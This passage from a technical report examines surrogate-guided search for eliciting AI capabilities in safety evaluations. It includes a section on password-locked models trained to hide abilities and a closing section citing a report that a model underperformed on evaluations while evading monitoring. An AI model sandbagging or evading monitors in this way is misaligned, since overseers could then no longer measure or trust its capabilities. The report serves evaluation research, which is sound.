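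Thinking Machines also found that the best learning rate changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512, so the retuning that Chen, Villar and Hayou describe may matter little to an evaluator that tests five widely spaced rates. Loss is easier to predict than a test score because a model can get gradually better at predicting text before it starts solving tasks.

Older studies of other kinds of software also found smooth landscapes. In 2018, Pushak and Hoos varied one numerical setting at a time in solvers for hard computational problems. For most settings, performance had a single peak. In *AutoML Loss Landscapes*, from 2022, they found that most landscapes for the settings of machine-learning methods had only a few strong interactions. In every landscape they studied, tuning each setting once, one after another, gave results statistically tied with the best. If this were true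 of language models, an evaluator could find the best configuration in the example by varying one setting at a time, which takes 25 tests.

*HPO × ELA* (Schneider and colleagues, also 2022) compared 30 tuning problems for XGBoost, which builds decision trees, with a standard collection of artificial test functions. The tuning problems resembled some of these functions, and search methods performed similarly on both. The artificial functions are therefore a reasonable stand-in for some tuning problems, but this doesn't show that the problems are easy. None of these studies from 2018 and 2022 covered scaffolds, tools or prompts.

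Fine-tuning seems to interact much more strongly with the scaffold than learning rate does with rank. Li and colleagues cite Polar, a system that trains a model by reinforcement learning while it works inside an existing scaffold. Training improved the same model by 0.6 points with Qwen Code, its developer's own scaffold, and by 22.6 points with Codex. An evaluator who tested only with Qwen Code would conclude that the training was useless. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a related finding that models fine-tuned on examples from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when moved to another.

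These results are evidence against the Add-Tree kernel's separate term for fine-tuning, and against choosing the best scaffold and the best recipe separately. Polar's results suggest that the best scaffold before training may not be the best one afterwards, though choosing the scaffold first and then fine-tuning within it still makes sense if an evaluator can do only a few fine-tuning runs.

### Models with deliberately hidden capabilities

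Fine-tuning can also cause a sudden jump in performance. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained language models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality example answers was often enough to fully recover the hidden ability without the password, and training on one task could also unlock others. When the researchers had no examples and could only grade the model's answers, reinforcement learning often worked too, but less reliably.

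A surrogate can't help find the password by searching over prompts, because every prompt without it scores badly and the scores don't show where the good prompts are. Suppose a locked model scores 10% without fine-tuning and 60% with it. An evaluator who tests only the 60 untuned configurations in the example will see scores near 10% everywhere, and the surrogate will predict about 10% for the rest with little uncertainty. But the search isn't hard once it includes fine-tuning, because a single random test has a 94% chance of using it.

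This assumes that all 15 recipes work, and whether they do depends on the training data. A recipe with weak examples may teach the model to keep giving weak answers, whatever the learning rate. Data quality is therefore the setting most likely to cause a jump, and it has no obvious numerical scale.

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues made the hidden ability harder to recover. They compared password-locked models with models trained by a more robust method based on circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal states when it starts to use the hidden ability. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability in both kinds of model. On a coding task, only fine-tuning worked for the more robust kind. Both teams built the jump into their models on purpose, so their experiments don't show how often ordinary models have one.

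## Does a surrogate find better configurations than random search?

Surrogate-guided searches over prompts and pipelines usually do slightly better than random search with the same budget, but sometimes do no better. In a comparison across ten tasks and three models, dropping weak prompts early helped more than the surrogate did. The largest gains seem to come from letting a language model propose the candidates.

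### How good random search already is

If an evaluator draws $n$ configurations at random from $N$, the best of them has an average rank of $(N+1)/(n+1)$. For 40 tests of 960 configurations, that is 961/41, or about 23rd best. The 40 also have an 88% chance of including at least one of the 48 best. Both figures hold however rugged the landscape is, though noisy scores make it harder to tell which of the 40 is best.

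A surrogate can therefore beat random search by at most the gap between the best score and the 23rd best. If the top 23 configurations all score between 78% and 80%, that gap is at most 2 points. If one configuration scores 95% and the next 22 score between 70% and 80%, the gap is 15 to 25 points, but a surrogate will find the best configuration only if its neighbours' scores suggest that it is good.

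### Describing a prompt to a surrogate

The simplest way to represent a prompt to a surrogate is by its index in a list. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (2024) introduces MIPRO, the predecessor of MIPROv2, in which a language model writes candidate instructions and the software collects sets of solved examples. Each instruction and each set gets an index, and TPE chooses which combination to test. The surrogate estimates which part of a prompt raised the score, so the language model that writes the instructions doesn't have to.

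An index contains no information about the text it refers to. With 5 instructions, 50 example sets and 25 tests, each instruction gets five tests on average, but at least half of the example sets get none. TPE can learn which instructions work, but it has almost no basis for choosing among the example sets.

An embedding carries information about the text, but it has many dimensions. BERT, an older language model still used for embeddings, turns a text into 768 numbers. Two points drawn uniformly at random from a cube with 768 dimensions and sides of length 1 have a squared distance of about 768/6 = 128. With a length scale of 1, the squared exponential kernel gives them a correlation of $e^{-64}$, which is effectively zero. The Gaussian process then makes the same prediction for every untested prompt, and the search is random. With a length scale of $\sqrt{768} \approx 28$, the correlation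 is 0.92. Real embeddings aren't spread evenly and the software fits the length scales to the scores, but 25 scores are very few for fitting 768 length scales. High-dimensional variants of Bayesian optimization start by assuming that length scales grow with the number of dimensions.

InstructZero and INSTINCT, both from 2024, search a continuous space. A soft prompt is a list of numbers that an open model reads in place of words. InstructZero picks a short vector, expands it into a soft prompt, and has an open model turn that soft prompt and a few solved examples into an instruction in ordinary language. It then scores the instruction on the model under test and fits a Gaussian process to predict the score from the vector. INSTINCT replaces the Gaussian process with a neural network that uses the open model's hidden state. Both methods can produce instructions that nobody listed in advance.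 But a small step in the vector may leave the instruction unchanged or change it completely, so a continuous space doesn't guarantee smooth scores.

A deep kernel learns its own distance between prompts. Schneider, Wistuba and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperband-based Bayesian Optimization for Black-box Prompt Selection*, use one in their method, HbBoPs. It embeds the instruction and the examples separately, passes each embedding through its own small neural network, and combines the results into ten numbers with a third network. An ordinary kernel compares prompts by those ten numbers. The software chooses the networks' parameters and the kernel's length scales together, to maximize

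$$-\mathbf{v}^\top \mathbf{K}^{-1}\mathbf{v} - \log|\mathbf{K}|,$$

where $\mathbf{v}$ holds the measured errors on a standardized scale and $\mathbf{K}$ is the kernel matrix.

When two prompts both have an error of 1, the training objective is −0.3 if their correlation is 0.75 and −2 if it is zero. Training maximizes this objective, so it moves the prompts closer together. When one error is 1 and the other is −1, the objective is −7.2 at a correlation of 0.75 and −2 at zero, so training moves the prompts apart.

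The kernel could overfit, because the third network alone has 2,410 parameters and HbBoPs starts training the kernel as soon as it has four scores. Schneider and colleagues trained the kernel on the scores of 200 prompts for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found that the ten numbers also separated good prompts from bad ones among 50 others. But a search with a budget of 25 tests never has 200 scores.

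### A comparison on 250 prompts

Schneider and colleagues built 250 prompts for each of ten tasks by combining 5 instructions with 50 sets of five solved examples. The tasks were ARC, GSM8K and eight simple ones, such as finding antonyms or counting objects. The models were Claude 3 Haiku, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, all much weaker than current ones. Each search method could make as many model calls as testing 25 prompts in full would take, and they ran it 30 times for each pairing of task and model.

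Some of the methods drop weak prompts early, as SMAC does. TRIPLE-SH uses successive halving. It tests all 250 prompts on a few questions, drops the worse half, doubles the number of questions and repeats. On GSM8K, which has 1,319 validation questions, the budget allows about 17 questions per prompt in the first round. On ARC, which has 291, it allows about four, so TRIPLE-SH drops many good prompts by chance.

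Hyperband, the schedule in HbBoPs, runs several rounds of halving that start with different numbers of prompts and questions, so the search doesn't depend on one choice. In an example with 80 questions, one round starts by testing 8 prompts on 10 questions each, and the last round tests 4 prompts on all 80. The whole schedule tries 22 prompts with about as much computation as 12 complete tests, because prompts that advance keep their earlier results. HbBoPs uses its surrogate to choose which prompts enter each round, and reports only prompts that have been tested on every question. When the researchers let Hyperband report any prompt with a low error, it soon stopped improving because it kept reporting prompts that had done well on a few questions by chance.

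The results are errors on separate test questions, scaled so that the best of the 250 prompts gets 0 and the worst gets 1. The single-model columns are averages of the published results for each task.

| Method | Claude 3 Haiku | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.149 | 0.231 | 0.262 | 0.214 |
| Plain Gaussian process on embeddings | 0.150 | 0.229 | 0.256 | 0.211 |
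| MIPROv2 | 0.132 | 0.216 | 0.246 | 0.198 |
| High-dimensional Gaussian process | 0.137 | 0.210 | 0.207 | 0.185 |
| TRIPLE-SH (early stopping, no surrogate) | 0.135 | 0.170 | 0.171 | 0.159 |
| HbBoPs | 0.130 | 0.157 | 0.164 | 0.150 |

Three more methods beat random search. Compressing the embeddings to ten dimensions before fitting a Gaussian process gave 0.192, and EASE, which uses a neural network as its surrogate, gave 0.195. TRIPLE-GSE, which combines early stopping with a simple model of the embeddings, gave 0.158.

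The plain Gaussian process did no better than random search, although it was given the text of every prompt. HbBoPs reduced the error by 30%, but its lead over TRIPLE-SH and TRIPLE-GSE wasn't significant. Its lead was larger when less of the budget had been used, and after a quarter of the calls its error was 24% lower than TRIPLE-SH's.

These differences correspond to small gains in accuracy. If the best and worst prompts for a task are 20 points apart, random search finds a prompt that is on average 4.3 points below the best, and HbBoPs finds one that is on average 3.0 points below, a gain of 1.3 points. For Claude 3 Haiku, the strongest of the three models, the gain would be 0.4 points, and HbBoPs was hardly better than MIPROv2.

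The test questions also limit how well any search can do. HbBoPs had an error of only 0.029 on the validation questions, which the methods used to choose prompts, so it usually found a prompt close to the best of the 250. Most of its test error of 0.150 therefore comes from the difference between the two sets of questions. Eight of the ten tasks have 100 test questions each, so luck partly determines which prompt has the best test score.

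### The surrogate's share of the gain

HbBoPs combines a surrogate with early stopping, and Schneider and colleagues tested it with parts removed. They report how much each part reduced the validation error compared with the version before it. Multiplying these reductions gives the error of each version as a share of the plain Gaussian process's error:

| Version | Half the budget | Full budget |
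|---|---|---|
| Plain Gaussian process | 100% | 100% |
| Deep kernel on the whole prompt | 89% | 62% |
| Deep kernel with instruction and examples separate | 81% | 54% |
| Hyperband with random prompts, no surrogate | 43% | 48% |
| HbBoPs (Hyperband and deep kernel) | 34% | 33% |

With half the budget, the best surrogate without early stopping cut the error by 19%, and early stopping without a surrogate cut it by 57%. With the full budget, the two were about equal. Adding the surrogate to early stopping lowered the remaining error by 21% and 31%. The significance tests overstate the certainty of these comparisons because they treat successive results from one run as independent observations. The gains were smaller on the test questions, where the deep kernel without early stopping had an error of about 0.170, compared with 0.159 for TRIPLE-SH.

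The evaluator with 960 configurations and 4,000 task runs can use early stopping but can't run successive halving over the whole space, because the first round would have less than half a task for each configuration. The evaluator has to start with a subset of configurations. It could choose them at random, but a surrogate could plausibly choose better ones.

The choice of embedding model mattered little in Schneider and colleagues' experiment. Two other embedding models gave test errors of 0.150 and 0.158, neither significantly different from the original result. The choice mattered much more in Hu and colleagues' tests of ZOPO, which used a fixed distance. A deep kernel can adjust the distance to fit the scores, which may explain the difference.

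### Writing new prompts

All the methods in that comparison chose from the same list, so none could do better than the best of the 250 prompts. In most practical searches, the content of the list matters at least as much as how the search chooses from it. In 2024, Wan, Sun and colleagues compared searches over instructions with searches over solved examples. Zhu and colleagues report that, in that study, picking examples at random beat the best methods for optimizing instructions. Schneider and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that examples often matter more than the instruction, and that choosing both well usually gives the best result. An evaluator who fits a surrogate to ten instructions and never varies the examples may therefore do worse than one who picks examples at random.

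Zhu and colleagues' own results suggest that new prompts can matter even more. In their simplest method, hill climbing, a language model sees the current prompt and a summary of its errors and writes three new versions. The best of these replaces the current prompt if it scores higher. The search tests 30 new prompts in ten steps. SAGE follows the same steps with its code-writing agents. The table shows the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3.1 on test questions.

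| Method | XBRL Formula | FiNER | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 67.5% | 70.7% | 63.7% |
| MIPROv2 | 69.5% | 72.3% | not reported |
| Hill climbing with model-written edits | 85.5% | 77.5% | 78.0% |
| SAGE | 86.5% | 76.5% | 79.2% |

On XBRL Formula, hill climbing beat MIPROv2 by 16 points, about four times the standard error of the difference. On FiNER, it led by 5 points, less than two standard errors. MIPROv2 improved on the original prompt by only about 2 points on each task, which could be noise.

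This comparison between hill climbing and a surrogate is confounded by differences in how the prompts were written. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the new prompts for all three of Zhu and colleagues' methods, so those three can be compared with one another, but MIPROv2 was not controlled in the same way. A stronger model writes better candidates, so the gap may come from the model that wrote the prompts rather than from how the search chose among them. The hill climber's proposer also reads a summary of errors before each new attempt, whereas MIPROv2 writes all its candidates before the search begins. Isolating the surrogate's effect would require giving both methods the same proposer or, as Schneider and colleagues did, the same list of candidates.

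### Retrieval pipelines

Researchers have come closest to searching whole configurations in retrieval-augmented generation, where software finds relevant passages in a collection of documents and gives them to a language model with the question. Such a pipeline has many settings, including passage size, how many passages to retrieve, which model reranks them and whether to rewrite the question first.

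*RAISE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 search methods on seven question-answering tasks. The space has at least 34,000 configurations, and each method tested 30 of them, with three repeats. The score is the average of four measures of how closely an answer's wording matches the reference. TPE did better than random search on four tasks, by up to 2.6 points, and worse on three, by up to 4.6 points.

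Random search had the fourth-best average rank of the 13 methods, 5.6 against 5.1 for TPE. Coordinate descent, which tunes one setting at a time without a surrogate, came first with 4.6. If all 13 methods were equally good, each method's average rank over seven tasks would have a standard deviation of 1.4, and the best average rank would be about 4.6 by chance. So there is no good evidence that the top three methods are better than random search. The two worst methods, with average ranks of 10.6 and 11.4, probably are worse than random search.

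Chen and colleagues compared random search with 12 other methods on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two passages. In their main comparison, with 30 evaluations on this task, only 7 of the 12 beat random search. In a separate test with 20 evaluations, 11 did, and they describe the gains as modest but consistent. With three repeats, the results depend heavily on which configurations random search draws.

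*Agentic AutoRAG* (Strand, Jakob and colleagues, 2026) used ten repeats and a larger space, including 13 embedding models and 35 language models to write the answers. Besides random search and TPE, it tested an agent in which a language model chooses the next configuration. Each method tried 30 configurations on 100 questions, and the researchers then tested its best configuration on 300 new questions. After trying each configuration, one part of the agent checks whether the retrieved passages contained the answer, which shows whether retrieval or the answering model was at fault. Another part uses this diagnosis and public model rankings to propose the next configuration.

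| Method | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | MultiHop-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated options, no search | 70.2% | 25.4% | 54.4% |
| Random search | 77.4% | 27.0% | 70.6% |
| TPE | 78.4% | 30.1% | 72.4% |
| TPE with 30 earlier random tests for free | 78.6% | 30.1% | 73.1% |
| Language model that sees only scores | 81.9% | 29.8% | 78.0% |
| Full agent | 82.5% | 33.0% | 79.0% |

TPE beat random search by 1.0, 3.1 and 1.8 points, with standard errors of 2.3, 1.5 and 1.8 points, so only the gain on MuSiQue is about twice its standard error. Thirty more scores hardly helped TPE, which suggests that lack of data wasn't its only problem.

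A second experiment, on healthcare documents, optimized accuracy and cost together. Two of ten random searches reached 71.5% accuracy, compared with four of ten TPE searches and all ten runs of the agent. These accuracies were measured on the questions that guided the search, so they are probably too high for every method.

A small space makes random search even harder to beat. Strand and colleagues cite a study by Orbach and colleagues in which about ten tests matched the best result from testing all 162 pipelines. The best of ten random picks from 162 has an average rank of 15, so we would expect this result if the top 15 or so pipelines were about equally good.

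*IRAH* (2026) builds a search tree that separates the pipeline's structure and rough numerical choices from fine numerical adjustments. Add-Tree handles conditional settings in a similar way, but its tree organizes the kernel instead of the search.

### What a language model adds as a proposer

Even when it saw only past configurations and their scores, the language model in Strand and colleagues' experiment beat TPE by 3.5 points on HotpotQA and 5.6 on MultiHop-RAG, and was level with it on MuSiQue. The diagnosis and the rankings together added between 0.6 and 3.2 points. After ten tests, the full agent had matched or beaten TPE's result after 30.

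Part of this advantage wouldn't carry over to an evaluator. The space included 35 answering models, and a language model starts with information that some are stronger than others, whereas TPE has to get this by testing them. An evaluator tests one model and can't swap it for a better one. General knowledge about scaffolds may also be out of date for a new model. For example, Claude Code helped Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench but not Opus 4.1. In Strand and colleagues' experiment, taking the top-rated option for every setting without testing did worse than random search on all three tasks.

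Reading the failures is more likely to carry over. An agent that reads the logs can distinguish a scaffold that crashes from a prompt that misleads the model, which a surrogate can't do if it receives only a score of 30%.

Brunzema and colleagues tested how much a surrogate adds to Sara, their language-model agent, which consults a Gaussian process but can overrule it. They compared Sara with four alternatives: points spread evenly over the space, a slightly more systematic method than random search; Ax, a standard package for Bayesian optimization; LLAMBO, in which a language model proposes points without a surrogate; and Centaur, in which a language model works from the internal state of an evolutionary search. The table gives the median regret, or shortfall from the best possible result, over ten runs. The language models received a description of every problem except the first.

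| Problem | Evenly spread points | Ax | LLAMBO | Centaur | Sara with Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ackley function, 20 settings | 20.3 | 6.5 | 17.7 | 15.1 | 7.4 |
| Simulated Suzuki reaction | 64.2 | 1.3 | 38.6 | 20.5 | 0.5 |
| Neural network on Airlines data | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Neural network on Dionis data | 12.5 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 15.6 | 2.6 |

The surrogate's gains here are far larger than in any of the experiments on prompts or pipelines. On the simulated reaction, Ax reduced the regret from 64 to 1.3. All the settings in that problem, such as temperature and pressure, are numerical, so a smooth kernel suits them much better than it suits a list of prompts.

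With a description, LLAMBO found good regions quickly but then stopped improving on the reaction problems. Without one, it sometimes did worse than evenly spread points. Sara started as well as LLAMBO and then used the surrogate to refine the result. Without the description, Sara improved at about the same rate as Ax. Brunzema and colleagues cite a study by Ferreira and colleagues in which TPE and the evolutionary method CMA-ES beat pure language-model optimizers at tuning a language model.

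Prior knowledge of the benchmark can distort such comparisons. Brunzema and colleagues renamed the settings of standard test functions and moved their best points, but an agent without the surrogate still recognized some of the functions from its results and used what it knew about them. On random functions with 12 and 16 settings, which couldn't have been in the training data, the agent with the surrogate had a clear advantage. A similar problem could arise when a language model proposes prompts for a public benchmark, since the model may have seen prompts, or even answers, for that benchmark.

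Sara's tests included no prompts, scaffolds or tools. Brunzema and colleagues say that spaces such as changes to program code are outside Sara's scope for now, because treating each change as a separate category would ignore similarities between changes. An evaluator who wants to combine the two approaches on scaffolds would likewise need a useful measure of distance between scaffolds before the surrogate could add anything to the language model's suggestions.

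## How can an evaluator check a surrogate, and what does a failed search show?

A surrogate can pass every check an evaluator has the resources to run and still miss the best configuration. This matters little when the search succeeds, because a high score on new tasks is evidence of ability even if the surrogate was poor. When the search finds nothing, only the configurations that the evaluator drew at random support a conclusion that doesn't depend on smoothness.

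### How evaluators search now

METR's elicitation guidelines describe a manual search. The evaluator runs the model on a set of development tasks, reads the failures, fixes the most important causes and repeats. The evaluator can stop once they have dealt with every major type of failure, or once they have fixed the top five causes and new ones keep appearing. The model then attempts separate test tasks. METR had not run a full evaluation this way when it published the guidelines, and calls them "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". An example protocol from METR (2024) follows the same order and includes a token budget and a number of runs for each task.

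UK AISI's July 2025 protocol includes a baseline, a pilot study and separate training and test data. Researchers also report what didn't work so that colleagues don't try it again. AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and says current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. In October 2025, it analysed 6,390 transcripts of its agent tests and found refusals and faulty tool use, either of which can make a capable model look weak. NAAIMES (2026), an international best-practice document, refers readers to other guides, including METR's, for advice on scaffold design.

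Developers also test several versions of the same model. Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of Claude Opus 5, which doesn't refuse harmful requests, to measure whether the model could run an influence campaign by itself. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had another model grade 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts from four snapshots for signs of refusal or deliberate inaccuracy, according to a system card passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*.

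Some evaluations deliberately don't search for the best set-up. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports tests with a simple scaffold and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, which keeps results comparable over time. AISI acknowledges that these tests understate what models can do.

Neither METR's guidelines nor UK AISI's accounts of its methods mention a surrogate-guided search, although evaluators may have used one without publishing it. The closest thing is a plan in UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* to forecast a model's performance with a large token budget from runs with smaller budgets. This might work because each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount in UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. If a model solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, it gains about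 5.4 percentage points per doubling, so the forecast for 100 million tokens is about 35%.

The forecast is less reliable for a single task. No model that AISI tested could complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network, with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who tested only smaller budgets would see only failures, and a curve fitted to those results would predict failure at larger budgets too.

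### Checking a surrogate with 40 tests

The evaluator with 960 configurations and 40 tests could divide the budget like this:

| Use | Tests |
|---|---|
| Random configurations, before fitting a surrogate | 20 |
| Repeats of configurations already tested | 3 |
| Tested configurations with only the wording changed | 5 |
| Configurations that the surrogate picks | 8 |
| Random configurations during the search | 3 |
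| The best configuration, on 100 new tasks | 1 |

The surrogate guides only 8 of the 40 tests, so checking takes up a large share of the total. The same checks would take up a much smaller share of 400 tests.

Repeating an evaluation three times gives a noise estimate that is uncertain by about 40%, so it can reveal only large faults. METR's guidelines list very high variance between runs as a red flag, such as when an agent scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on the same task. The cause may be a crash, an ambiguous task or a lucky guess.

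**Leave-one-out predictions.** The evaluator hides one of the 20 random scores, predicts it from the other 19, and does the same for each score in turn. A Gaussian process gives all 20 predictions at once:

$$\mu_{-i} = y_i - \frac{[K^{-1}y]_i}{[K^{-1}]_{ii}}, \qquad \sigma_{-i}^2 = \frac{1}{[K^{-1}]_{ii}},$$

where $y$ holds the scores measured from the average and $K$ includes the noise. With two noise-free configurations whose correlation is 0.75, the formula predicts 0.75 times the other's score, as in the search example. It keeps the kernel weights that the software fitted to all 20 scores, which flatters the surrogate. Refitting the weights without the hidden score takes little compute and is fairer.

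Rank correlation then measures whether the surrogate puts the configurations in the right order. Here are five invented results:

| Configuration | Predicted | Measured | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 44% | 38% | 2 |
| 3 | 41% | 46% | 1 |
| 4 | 38% | 41% | 1 |
| 5 | 36% | 30% | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so the rank correlation is $1 - \frac{6 \times 6}{5 \times (5^2 - 1)} = 0.7$. Five configurations are far too few to trust this correlation. Even with 20 configurations, a correlation below about 0.45 could easily be chance.

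A surrogate that has learned nothing predicts each hidden score as the average of the other 19. Hiding a high score lowers that average and hiding a low score raises it, so the predictions come out in exactly the reverse order and the correlation is −1 rather than zero. The safest comparison is to shuffle the 20 scores among the configurations a few hundred times, refit the surrogate each time, and count how often the shuffled data give a correlation as high as the real one. This requires no further runs of the language model.

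**Interval coverage.** About 19 of the 20 hidden scores should fall inside the surrogate's 95% intervals. If the intervals are right and the errors are independent, four or more misses happen less than 2% of the time. If the intervals actually contain only 80% of scores, four or more misses happen 59% of the time, so the check will often fail to detect the problem. Good coverage also doesn't show that a surrogate is useful. One that predicts 40% for everything, plus or minus 22 points, would have about the right coverage but wouldn't help in choosing what to test.

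To check a surrogate's assumed correlation between wordings, the evaluator has to create pairs of configurations that differ only in wording, because twenty random configurations contain on average only 0.6 such pairs. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points across the space and 4.9 points of noise, the root-mean-square difference between two wordings is 9.9 points when their correlation is 0.75 and 15.7 when they are unrelated. Suppose the evaluator tests five pairs and rejects an assumed correlation of 0.75 if their root-mean-square difference is above 14.7 points. This test would reject a correct assumption 5% of the time and would detect unrelated wordings only about half the time.

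An evaluator can check a surrogate by testing some randomly chosen configurations during the search. The surrogate's own picks are those it predicts will score well, so they reveal little about its errors elsewhere. A random pick might score 60% where the surrogate predicted 35%. The evaluator should record every prediction before running the test, because a refitted surrogate can match almost any score.

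The last test corrects for luck, which would lift the best of 40 equally good configurations about 11 points above its true score.

If the surrogate's ranking is no better than the shuffled ones, the evaluator should drop it and use the remaining tests on random configurations, stopping early on weak ones. In the comparison on 250 prompts, early stopping without a surrogate did almost as well as HbBoPs.

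### What random draws guarantee

Suppose a fraction $q$ of the configurations count as good. A random draw misses them with probability $1 - q$, so $n$ independent draws all miss with probability

$$(1 - q)^n.$$

This holds for any landscape, because it makes no use of how the scores are arranged. To be 95% sure of at least one hit, the evaluator needs enough draws to bring this probability down to 5%:

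| Good fraction | Draws for 95% confidence | Chance of a hit with 40 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 29 | 99% |
| Top 5% | 59 | 87% |
| Top 1% | 299 | 33% |
| Top 0.1% | 2,995 | 4% |

Drawing without repeats from a small list does slightly better, but it would still take 912 draws to be 95% sure of testing the single best of the 960 configurations.

The fraction of good configurations depends on what the evaluator put on the list. If the only good configurations were the 60 without fine-tuning, 23 random draws would miss them all 23% of the time. An evaluator who cares about configurations both with and without fine-tuning can draw half the sample from each group, but the guarantee for each group is then based on half as many draws.

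A more serious problem is that the list may omit the configuration that would succeed, so even the top 1% of the list can be far below the model's best. An evaluator who lists only token budgets up to 10 million could test all 960 configurations and never see "The Last Ones" completed. In AISI's cyber experiments, about 8% of tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

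### When the kernel is wrong

A surrogate can support a much stronger claim, that no untested configuration is likely to beat the best one found. This claim depends on the kernel. In the earlier example with strong interactions, a kernel that only counts matching settings gave an estimated error of 4.4 points when the actual error was 9.5. Suppose the best score so far is 60% and the surrogate predicts 50% for each of 100 untested configurations. About one of them would be expected to score above 60% if the standard deviation is 4.4 points, and about 15 if it is 9.5.

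The regret bounds described earlier assume a correct kernel. Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, work out what happens when it is only approximately right. They assume that the true scores lie within $\epsilon$, at every configuration, of some function that the kernel allows with a norm of at most $B$. They then prove a bound on cumulative regret over $T$ tests of the order

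$$B\sqrt{\gamma_T T} + \gamma_T\sqrt{T} + \epsilon\, T\sqrt{\gamma_T},$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. After division by $T$, the first two terms shrink as the search goes on if the kernel is smooth enough, but the third becomes $\epsilon\sqrt{\gamma_T}$, which doesn't shrink. A longer search therefore can't make up for a wrong kernel.

A simple case shows why no method can avoid a loss of this kind. Suppose the kernel allows only constant scores, and every configuration scores 40% except one, which scores 60%. A constant of 50% is within 10 points of every score, so $\epsilon$ is 10. Nothing in the other 959 scores indicates where the exception is. Forty tests have a 4% chance of finding it, and if they miss it, each test has a regret of 20 points. Bogunovic and Krause prove the general result that no algorithm can avoid a cumulative loss proportional to $\epsilon T$.

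If the evaluator knows $\epsilon$, Bogunovic and Krause's method widens the surrogate's uncertainty to allow for it. Their other method, which doesn't need to know $\epsilon$, works in rounds of 1, 2, 4, 8 tests and so on, and always tests the candidate the surrogate is least certain about. After each round, it drops every candidate whose optimistic estimate is below the best pessimistic estimate, then starts the next round with a surrogate that has no data. Because the estimates may be wrong, this can eliminate the best configuration. Bogunovic and Krause prove that a near-optimal one always survives, but it may be further from the best when $\epsilon$ is larger.

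In practice the evaluator also has to estimate the kernel's length scales from the scores, and the estimates can be wrong. *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2019) gives an example in which the function is almost a straight line except for one bump, which contains the maximum. The search has tested only points outside the bump, so the fitted length scales are too long, the confidence intervals don't contain the true function, and the search keeps testing near a lower peak. Averaging over many plausible length scales doesn't help, since nearly all of them are too long. Leave-one-out checks wouldn't help either, because the surrogate predicts the tested points well.

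Berkenkamp and colleagues' remedy is to gradually shorten the length scales and raise the norm bound as the search continues, regardless of the scores. This makes the surrogate less certain about untested regions, so the search has to explore them. They prove that average regret then falls to zero even though the evaluator knows neither the length scales nor $B$, provided the kernel depends only on the difference between two inputs and the adjustment isn't too fast.

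The guarantee doesn't apply until the length scales are short enough and the norm bound is large enough to include the true function. Regret can stay high until then, and the evaluator can't know when that point is reached. One suitable rate of adjustment is $\log t$, where $t$ is the number of tests. At that rate, if the initial length scales are five times too long, correcting them takes about $e^5 \approx 148$ tests. An evaluator with 40 tests would stop long before the guarantee applied.

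### What a search that finds nothing shows

Suppose the evaluator is worried about any configuration with a true score of 70% or more. A configuration with a true score of exactly 70% will measure below 70% about half the time, so the evaluator treats any measured score above 62% as a possible hit, which catches 96% of such configurations. None of the 23 random configurations measures above 62%. The evaluator can then say with 95% confidence that fewer than 13% of the listed configurations, or about 120, have a true score of 70% or more. If all 40 tests had been random, that limit would be about 70 configurations.

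These figures are based on scores, which reflect a model's ability only if it tried. OpenAI reports that, in tests that pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, the model could underperform on evaluations without being detected. If a model underperforms with every configuration, all the scores will be too low, and the surrogate and the random sample will be wrong in the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that seeing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings.

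The evaluator can test the whole search procedure on a model with a known hidden ability. METR suggests using a password-locked model as an adversarial check. If the search misses the hidden ability, its failure to find an ability in the real model is weak evidence that the model lacks it. If the search succeeds, that shows only that it can find abilities hidden in the same way. *The Elicitation Game* points out that people have sometimes discovered a model's abilities long after its release.

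METR also wants evaluators to declare that they don't think another team could significantly improve on their score, and ideally to have another team try. A second team can change the list of configurations, for example by writing a new tool, which no search over the original 960 could do.

### Should safety testers use surrogates?

A surrogate carries little risk as long as it only suggests what to test. If it leads the evaluator to a configuration that scores 80% on new tasks, that result is valid whether or not the kernel suited the problem. But bad suggestions still use up tests that could have gone to random draws, and keeping some random picks limits this waste.

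Surrogates also let other researchers repeat the search. A hand search depends on who did it, and METR warns that an evaluator's discretion over which runs to exclude or repeat should never lower the score. Publishing the candidate list, kernel and random seed leaves less room for discretion. But a person still writes the list, and its contents may matter more than the order in which the search goes through them.

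The greatest danger is false reassurance. When a surrogate gives every untested configuration less than a 1% chance of crossing a danger threshold, that figure mostly reflects the kernel's assumptions, though readers may mistake it for a measurement. Evaluators can avoid this by basing negative claims only on the random draws. They can also recompute the figure with much lower correlations, which requires no new evaluations, to show readers how much it depends on the kernel.

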